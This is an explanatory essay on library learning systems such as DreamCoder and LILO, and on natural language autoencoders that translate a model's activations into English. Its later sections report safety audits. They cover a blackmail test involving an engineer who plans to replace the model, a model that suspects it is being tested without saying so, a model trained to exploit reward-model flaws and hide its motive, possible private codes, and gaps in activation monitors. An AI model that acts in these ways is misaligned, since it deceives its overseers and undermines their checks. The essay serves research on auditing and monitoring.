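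The agents' lasting memories may have helped the shorthand accumulate, because the same agents could keep using terms they already knew. In the small networks' games, by contrast, regularly replacing the networks made the codes more orderly. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how codes evolve in populations of agents. One of the project's leaders is Simon Kirby, who also worked on the relearning experiments with Ren and colleagues. Researchers could use the platform to test whether a steady supply of newcomers would keep AI agents' language easier to learn and also make it easier for people to read.

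## Programs in a language the system extends itself

Functions in a programming language have definitions that anyone can look up, whereas the symbols that networks invent in communication games have no meaning beyond the networks' use of them, so people have to work out each one by observation. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presented a system that builds up a programming language as it learns. The system starts with a few basic operations, solves problems by writing programs, and defines a new function when similar code keeps recurring. Researchers call this library learning. A neural network guides the search for programs, but the library consists of symbols.

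### Search, compression and practice

Each task is a set of examples, such as [3, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 3], and the system has to find a program that turns every input into the right output. It works in cycles of three phases:

1. In the waking phase, it tries programs one after another, starting with those that the neural network rates as most probable for the task. It keeps up to five of the best solutions.
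2. In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that its solutions have in common and adds the most useful pieces to its library as new functions.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network to predict solutions. Since 100 or 200 tasks are too few for this, it also assembles random programs from the library, runs them to create new tasks, and solves those.

The number of programs to try is roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the number of function calls in the solution and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. With 10 plausible functions and a solution of 12 calls, there are 10¹², or a trillion, programs. If new library functions shorten the solution to 5 calls but raise the number of plausible functions to 15, there are 15⁵, or about 760,000. If the network can then narrow the choice to 4 functions at each step, 4⁵ = 1,024 remain.

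The abstraction phase chooses functions by description length, measured in bits:

total length = L(library) + Σ L(program | library)

The first term is the length of the library's definitions. The second is the total length of the solutions written with those definitions. A new function lengthens the library, so it is worth adding only if it shortens the solutions by more. It also slightly increases the number of bits needed for every choice of function. Picking one of 16 equally probable functions takes 4 bits, and picking one of 32 takes 5.

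### From repeated code to a named function

Ellis and colleagues illustrate the abstraction phase with two simple tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting 1 from every number. In simplified notation, with "join" for putting an item at the front of a list, the first solutions are:

double(l) = if(empty(l), nil, join(plus(first(l), first(l)), double(rest(l))))

decrement(l) = if(empty(l), nil, join(minus(first(l), 1), decrement(rest(l))))

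Both programs go through the list and do something to each item, but they don't share this pattern word for word, because doubling uses first(l) twice. DreamCoder therefore rewrites its solutions in equivalent ways. It can rewrite first(l) + first(l) as the function x → x + x applied to first(l). The two programs then differ only in their names and in which function they apply, and the system can define the rest once:

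map(f, l) = if(empty(l), nil, join(f(first(l)), map(f, rest(l))))

double(l) = map(x → plus(x, x), l)

decrement(l) = map(x → minus(x, 1), l)

The original programs have 13 and 12 symbols, or 25 in total, counting every name and number to the right of the equals signs. The new version has 12 for "map" and 6 for each program, or 24 in total. It is only one symbol shorter, but the difference grows with each further task. A third program that squares every number would take 13 symbols without "map" and 6 with it, bringing the totals to 38 and 30.

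Finding such a function is much harder than checking that it helps. This example has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, which DreamCoder handles by storing their common parts only once, in a structure with about a million nodes. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) points out that keeping every candidate function would be wasteful, because many of them overlap in what they explain and each makes the library longer.

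### Reading a function through its definition

After six cycles on list problems, DreamCoder found a sorting program with only five function calls. The program takes the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The function for the nth largest number uses a maximum function, which uses "filter", a function that keeps the items that pass a test. Someone who doesn't know what the maximum function does can look up its definition. The function might keep the numbers that no number in the list exceeds, and take the first of them.

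A reader can also work out what an edit would do. If someone changed "exceeds" to "equals or exceeds", no number would pass the test, because every number equals itself. The maximum function and sorting would then fail, but "map" would work as before.

Expanding definitions helps a reader less the more deeply they are nested. Written entirely in the initial operations, the sorting program has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues call it long and cryptic. (They estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years, whereas finding the library version took less than ten minutes.) If every function called three others from the level below, ten levels would expand into 59,049 calls. At some point a reader has to rely on the functions' names, and DreamCoder doesn't supply meaningful ones. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) note in *LILO* that deciphering DreamCoder's libraries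 can take both knowledge of the subject and familiarity with lambda calculus, the formal notation they are written in.

A person can read the functions that DreamCoder has learned, but the network that guides which ones the search uses is as opaque as any other neural network.

### What DreamCoder learned

Ellis and colleagues tested the system in eight domains, six of which are shown in the table. The other two involved patterns in text, such as dates and prices, and equations for curves.

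| Domain | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 218, half for testing | about 20 new functions, including those for sorting |
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | 79.6% of test tasks, up from 3.7% before learning |
| Line drawings | 160, half for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Block towers | 107, half for testing | nearly 100% of test tasks |
| Physical laws | 60 | 93% |
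| Basic list programs, starting from a minimal language | 20 | all |

In a text-editing task, the example might be "Alan Turing" → "A.T.", and the correct output for "Grace Hopper" would then be "G.H." With more computing time, DreamCoder solved 84.3% of these tasks, compared with 82.4% for the best program in a 2017 competition. That program received a hand-made set of operations for each problem, while DreamCoder had learned one library for all of them.

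The researchers also tested versions of the system with parts removed. In every domain where they made this comparison, the full system solved more test tasks than versions without the network or without new functions. It also beat a version that saved whole solutions without looking for common parts. In drawing and tower building, no alternative solved more than 60% of the test tasks.

For the physical laws, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general list operations such as "map", but no concept of a vector. Over eight cycles, it defined vector operations and then a function for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. This is good evidence that compression can find concepts that people use. But the examples were numbers that fit known formulas, not raw observations, and the 93% covers only laws that the system practiced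 on.

DreamCoder typically took about a day to learn a domain on 20 to 100 processors. It took about five days on 64 processors to learn the basic list programs, for which it started with only a few operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, including a basic form of recursion.

### Language models as programmers

LILO uses a language model for much of the search, because the model has already learned many concepts that DreamCoder would have to discover. A separate algorithm, Stitch, does the compression. In text editing, many solutions contained "a or e or i or o or u", so Stitch turned this expression into a function called fn_42. A second language model then generated the name vowel_regex and a description, based on how programs used the function. Programs could then express a consonant as "not vowel_regex".

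The table shows the average percentage of test tasks that each version solved over three runs.

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, library without names | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, library with names | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
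| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Unnamed functions made the language model worse at every kind of task, and naming them recovered only part of the loss. The full system's library made a sizable difference only in drawing, where LILO's results also varied greatly between runs. The best evidence for the libraries comes from a separate test, in which Grand and colleagues froze them and searched for programs without a language model. In drawing, this search solved 0.9% of tasks with the basic operations, 30.6% with DreamCoder's library and 41.1% with LILO's.

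Some of the automatic descriptions were wrong. One said that a drawing function doubled a length that actually stayed constant. A reader can catch such a mistake by reading the code, but couldn't catch a wrong description of a vector by looking at its numbers.

### Whether later programs reuse the functions

A library function that no later program uses is just a named piece of one solution. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for reuse in two systems that solve mathematics problems with language models. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, small theorems meant for use in larger proofs, but only one appeared word for word in two final proofs. TroVE, which writes Python functions, successfully reused a function on three of 3,201 questions. Without the ability to reuse functions, it did significantly better on two of the four sets of questions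 tested. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), by the same researchers, found that LEGO-Prover's advantage over a simpler method disappeared when both had the same computing budget.

Si later worked on *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which did better and kept its library to fewer than 100 lemmas. It groups similar lemmas, looks for a more general lemma that covers each group, and deletes lemmas it rarely uses. A proof checker verifies every lemma. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, DreamProver proved 181 of 303 test theorems in inequalities, number theory and combinatorics. Hilbert, which splits theorems into smaller ones but keeps no library, proved 136. DreamProver's proofs were about half as long and took about half as many tokens, though this count appears to leave out the tokens used to build the library.

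*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents that write programs for robots. Some agents inherited a library of code and notes from earlier tasks, while others had the same development time but started each task with nothing. For agents that already succeeded 30% to 80% of the time, the library raised the success rate by 12 points on average. It added only 3 points for agents below that range and 0.9 for those above it. The weaker agents rarely reused what they had saved, and the stronger ones had little room to improve.

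In 105 cluttered simulated scenes, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library of functions, 42.4% with its own library and 60.6% with one written by another model. One model can therefore use functions written by another, which is much harder with vectors. But mistakes in a library also carry over to the model using it. *From Abstraction to Action* (2026), which had language models design their own sets of functions, reports that a single basic design error could make a library worse than none.

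### Whether people understand them

Compression alone doesn't guarantee readable code. Some programmers compete to write the shortest possible program in the language Perl, with famously incomprehensible results. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, therefore measure length with a language model:

length = −log p(library) − Σ log p(program | library)

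Librarian measures a program's length by its probability, so code that resembles what people usually write counts as shorter. It cut the length of collections of Python programs by 47%. Programs called each new function about five times on average, although 38% of the functions were used only once. Four judges compared 19 pairs of rewritten programs without knowing their scores. Their preferences matched the probability-based measure best, though token count was also a reasonable guide. However, the judges had co-written the paper, and the comparison measured their preferences rather than their ability to predict what the code does.

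*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) searched scientific software for formulas worth implementing by hand. In PROJ, a library for making maps, log((1 + x)/(1 − x)) appears on at least eight lines. Some of these lines invert the fraction, which is equivalent to replacing x with −x. The system recognized them all as one function, and an expert then wrote a fast and accurate version. With such functions available, the accuracy of one PROJ calculation rose from 56.0% to 93.5%. An expert has to understand a function to implement it well, so this is fairly strong evidence that the learned functions are readable, at least for short formulas and specialist readers.

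People also choose functions differently. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), 60 people built a series of patterns from simple shapes and could save any intermediate pattern for later use. When groups of four patterns shared a hidden component, the patterns people saved shortened the whole series more than those chosen by a DreamCoder-style algorithm, which compresses only past solutions. People seem to save what they expect to need, so a library that compresses only past solutions may contain functions that a person wouldn't think to look for. People also like to name what they save. In a similar study, *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026), participants gave custom names to 80% of the patterns counted.

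### Concepts without a short definition

Programs are well suited to the aspirin fact. A library might contain the function

selectivity(drug) = IC50(drug, COX-2) / IC50(drug, COX-1)

which gives 30 / 3.5, or about 8.6, for aspirin. If someone changed 3.5 to 35, the result would fall to about 0.86. Every program that uses the function would then treat aspirin as stronger against COX-2, and nothing would change for ibuprofen. Programs can also contain numbers that vary continuously. In the curve-fitting tasks, DreamCoder chose the form of each equation by search and adjusted its numbers by gradient descent.

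A program can in principle compute anything a neural network can, but one that recognized bananas in photographs might have to list millions of weights, and it would be no easier to read than the network. DreamCoder's functions are readable because they are short, and many everyday concepts have no short, exact definition. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they chose problems with crisp symbolic solutions and that most real data is messier. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applies the same kind of compression to the meanings of events, treating events as changes from one state to another, but the states still need a symbolic description.

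One solution is to let programs call neural networks. The robot agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments write ordinary Python, which can use a network to find objects in an image. In one task, a program written without a library copied its gripper's angle from the banana's recorded position. The fingers landed on top of the banana, and all ten attempts failed. With an inherited function that finds the banana's long axis and grips across it, all ten succeeded. A person can read and change the rule to grip across the long axis, but not how the network decides which pixels belong to a banana.

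Judgments about evidence are also hard to turn into code. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, collected procedures that language models had used repeatedly, such as weighing the evidence about a suspect in a murder mystery. They wrote each procedure in English and had a language model carry it out in a separate call. With DeepSeek-V3, accuracy averaged 67.4% across five kinds of task, compared with 48.3% when the procedures were Python functions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 77.7% and 69.8%. Some of the English procedures' advantage comes from the separate calls, since models did worse on every task when they read the same instructions in their main context.

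These English procedures are easier to read than lambda calculus, and anyone can edit them. But the effect of an edit depends on how a language model interprets it. If someone edited the procedure to weigh motive more than opportunity, they could guess which suspects would look more guilty, but they couldn't work out the verdict by following the definition.

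## Translating a model's vectors into English and back

A language model's activations, unlike a library function, have no definition that people can look up. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to translate activations into ordinary English, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

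The model under study is unchanged and still computes with its own vectors. English is only the bottleneck between the two copies. Because English has a grammar, a description can in principle show who plans to deceive whom, which a list of words can't. The accuracy of the rebuilt vector also roughly indicates how much of a model's state can be expressed in words.

### Training the describer and the rebuilder

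Let h be the activation at one token in one layer of the model. The describer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with h in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description z of a few short paragraphs, less than 500 tokens in all. The rebuilder reads z and outputs a vector. It has the same layers as the original model, up to the one that h came from, followed by a small learned adjustment. Both networks train to reduce

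loss = average of ‖h − rebuilder(z)‖²

over activations from a large collection of text.

This loss does not require z to be English, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the describer wrote nonsense, since it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore trained the describer and the rebuilder on examples first. To make the examples, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts cut off at random points and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. For a passage of Korean history that ended with "Annals of the Jos", its answer included the need to finish the name "Joseon". The describer learned to write such answers from the activations at the same points, and the rebuilder learned to turn the answers back into activations.

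In the main stage, the rebuilder can learn by ordinary gradient descent because it has a text to read and a target vector to match. The describer outputs discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement instead, like the speaker in a referential game. In the NLAs for open models, the describer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training compares the rebuilder's errors on them. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so training makes the description with an error of 0.3 more probable and the one with an error of 0.5 less probable. A penalty also keeps the describer's writing style close to what it was at the start of this stage.

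### How much of the vector survives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success with the usual reconstruction score, on which a perfect copy gets 1. The first stage of training typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score uses squared errors, which makes the copies seem closer than they are. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what the average vector would give, so the copy's distance from the original is √0.3, or about 55%, of the average vector's distance.

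Some loss is likely because the text can carry less information than the vector. At 17 bits per token, 500 tokens carry at most 8,500 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers can carry up to 65,536. Fluent English of that length carries far fewer bits because so much of it is predictable.

A description can score highly without capturing the model's thinking, because an activation depends heavily on the latest words in the text and a describer can quote them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how well activations from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could be rebuilt from quoted text alone. (Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original NLAs, so this is not an independent test.) They trained a rebuilder that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it scored 0.64. An NLA whose describer read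 the activations at 12 consecutive positions scored about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text. Their standard NLA, which read one activation at a time, copied only 2.8.

An NLA may fail to rebuild part of a vector because that part is impossible to put into words, because the description is poor or too short, or because the rebuilder decodes it incorrectly. Training longer is one way to help distinguish these causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled, so some of what was missing early on could be put into words but had been badly described or badly rebuilt.

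A comparison with an arbitrary code would be more direct. Suppose the same two networks could reach a score of 0.95 using 500 arbitrary symbols, but only 0.75 using 500 tokens of English. The difference would show how much using English lowers the score. Researchers could also subtract the rebuilt vector from the original and study the remainder. If a probe could tell from the remainder whether aspirin's ratio was eight or nine, the description had left out something that English can easily express. If changing the remainder had no effect on the model's behavior, it might be noise. If changing it altered the behavior in a consistent way that neither people nor a well-trained describer could explain, the remainder might contain something that words can't express.

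Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a model could be unable to verbalize some safety-relevant information. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, might be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools could detect it.

### Better copies and less useful descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions become more informative as the copies improve, using five tests with known answers. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they measure progress in training but not whether anyone needs an NLA to get the answers.

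Bazzani and Mossing used tests closer to the work of an auditor, someone who investigates a model for hidden problems. They found that training can go on too long. Every test score improved greatly in the first 100 rounds, but the scores diverged over the next 400.

| What the description should reveal | Score after the first 100 rounds | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model had learned to hide, or a concept that researchers had added to its activations | Rose for most of training | The describer was still learning |
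| How the model solved a math problem, or when a passage was written | Fell | This information did little to help rebuild the vector |
| A blogger's age, or whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed about the same | The activations may contain little of this information |

The middle row helps distinguish information that can't be put into words from information that was described badly. The describer initially mentioned solution methods and historical periods, but did so less often as its reconstruction score improved. This information could therefore be put into words, but training for reconstruction led the describer to favor other details.

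### Identifying a vector and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal is the wrong test of an explanation, because a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose a description contains two claims, that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The rebuilder may need only the first claim to reconstruct the vector. If so, deleting the second would not lower the score, and a false account of the activation's purpose could score as well as a true one.

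This is a sound objection to treating the reconstruction score as evidence that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld instead suggest editing the explanatory part of a description and checking whether the rebuilt vector changes. If the vector doesn't change, the score doesn't support the explanation. If it does, researchers can add the change to the model's activation and test whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation predicts.

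Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already made some edits of this kind. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt both versions. They then added the difference to the original activation:

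Δ = rebuilder(edited description) − rebuilder(original description)

new activation = h + α ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the edit. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided that problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, odd answers became more common, and the edit worked better than adding a random vector. The edit didn't tell the model to give an odd number, so this is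 better evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the result doesn't show whether the described state was a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers.

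The English description is also not yet a substitute for the vector. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6's activation in the couplet with the vector rebuilt from the edited description, the ending didn't change. The same replacement worked in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had found the plan for the rhyme.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. In one simulation, the model learned that an engineer named Kyle planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. If a model recognizes the situation as a test, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it will act in real use. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario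 designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happened, the researchers described the activations of 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as suspicious if any of the 50 indicated awareness of a test. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never expressed suspicion in that test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

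Checking 50 descriptions per transcript makes the measure sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate for real conversations suggests that such errors are rare on ordinary text, but they may be more common on text that looks like a benchmark.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried to change the model's suspicion and see whether the measure changed too. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Adding a vector for "being tested" to the activations also raised the measure, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

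Šekrst and Geld object that an activation tracking artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The experiments show that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested. Researchers could try to separate such a belief from a response to wording or formatting by using awkwardly formatted requests from real users and natural-looking prompts that the model has good reason to think are tests.

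The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing. The 50 tokens usually didn't include the short passage where the model mentioned it, and even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage gave no sign of it. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a lack of suspicious descriptions that the model isn't suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

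### Finding a hidden motive

In another experiment, the researchers had planted what an auditor ought to find. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. According to the documents, the study had found 52 odd preferences shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model had then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why.

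An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in how reward models score answers. Without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. Features from sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as the fondness for chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

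This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Agents with NLAs also didn't find significantly more of the odd habits. When an agent could search the original training documents, it often found the fictitious study right away, and the NLA provided no benefit. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules, which had undervalued evidence from a model's internals, to give that evidence more credit. This change favored the NLA because it supplied such evidence.

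It is also unclear whether the describer got its information from the activation. It started as a copy of the misaligned model, so information about the fictitious study may already have been in its weights. Either source would give an auditor a useful lead, but only information from the activation would help show what the activation contains. A describer built from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 would be a better test, since its weights would contain no information about the study.

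### Reading or guessing

Descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and didn't become rarer during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the rebuilt vector more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify any one claim.

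Anthropic advises users to read descriptions for themes and confirm important findings by other methods. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they then found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that such confirmation is hardest to get where the tool matters most, because there are no faulty examples to find if a model is deceiving people for reasons of its own.

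A describer is a capable language model, so it might work out from an activation what the text was about and then make up plausible reasoning. Tests of NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, give this some support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions of activations from math problems after seeing only the problems. The best of ten imitations was as good as a real description for rebuilding the activation. Among descriptions of Gemma's activations before it correctly answered easy problems, 76% at least hinted at a suitable method, but only 16% contained anything like a chain of reasoning.

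The same tests included versions of a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar would buy that differed only in price. Guessing the average vector for these versions was more accurate than using any of the three NLAs. The NLA for Gemma did detect the price changes, but its errors were larger than the differences those changes made to the vectors. An NLA of this quality could probably show that a text compares aspirin's effects on two enzymes, but its description would not reliably show whether the ratio was eight or nine.

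Bazzani and Mossing provide evidence that descriptions can still add something. They asked Qwen3-8B about the native language of an essay's author, the period of a book passage and the age of a blogger. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. The NLA helped Qwen report what it could not otherwise put into words, though the NLA's describer might have learned to make some of these inferences itself.

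Descriptions have been less useful for predicting behavior. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's response. NLAs and several other ways of reading activations gave no better predictions than the transcript alone.

Invented claims may be easier to reduce. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds at the end of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead, because vague claims are rarely false.

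### A private code in plain English

Because the describer and the rebuilder train together, they could develop the kind of private code that paraphrasing is meant to expose. In some early runs without the first stage of training, the text did become garbled while the reconstruction score rose.

To look for subtler codes in normal-looking text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. The score fell much more when they shortened the descriptions to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but those changes also remove ordinary information. These results are good evidence that the NLAs relied mainly on the plain meaning of the text. But the writing got steadily worse, and the researchers think enough further training would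 probably produce a private code.

One safeguard is to have a separate model paraphrase every description before the rebuilder reads it. The reward would then favor meanings that survive paraphrase. But this could make reconstruction worse, because English often has no exact substitute for a precise phrase.

### Cost and monitoring

Training an NLA for Gemma 3, which has 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, not counting the first stage. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the describer writes up to 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript could take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full.

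Bazzani and Mossing reduced the cost by averaging the activations of neighboring tokens and describing the average. This helped reveal when Qwen had made up information because a tool was broken, since the signs were spread over the whole invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word appeared mostly at a single token. A monitor that averages activations to save money could therefore miss information that is present at only a few tokens.

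Other ways of monitoring models are becoming less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gave is that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. NLAs could serve as such monitors, but a tool that missed suspicion the model had already expressed in writing would be a poor main safeguard.
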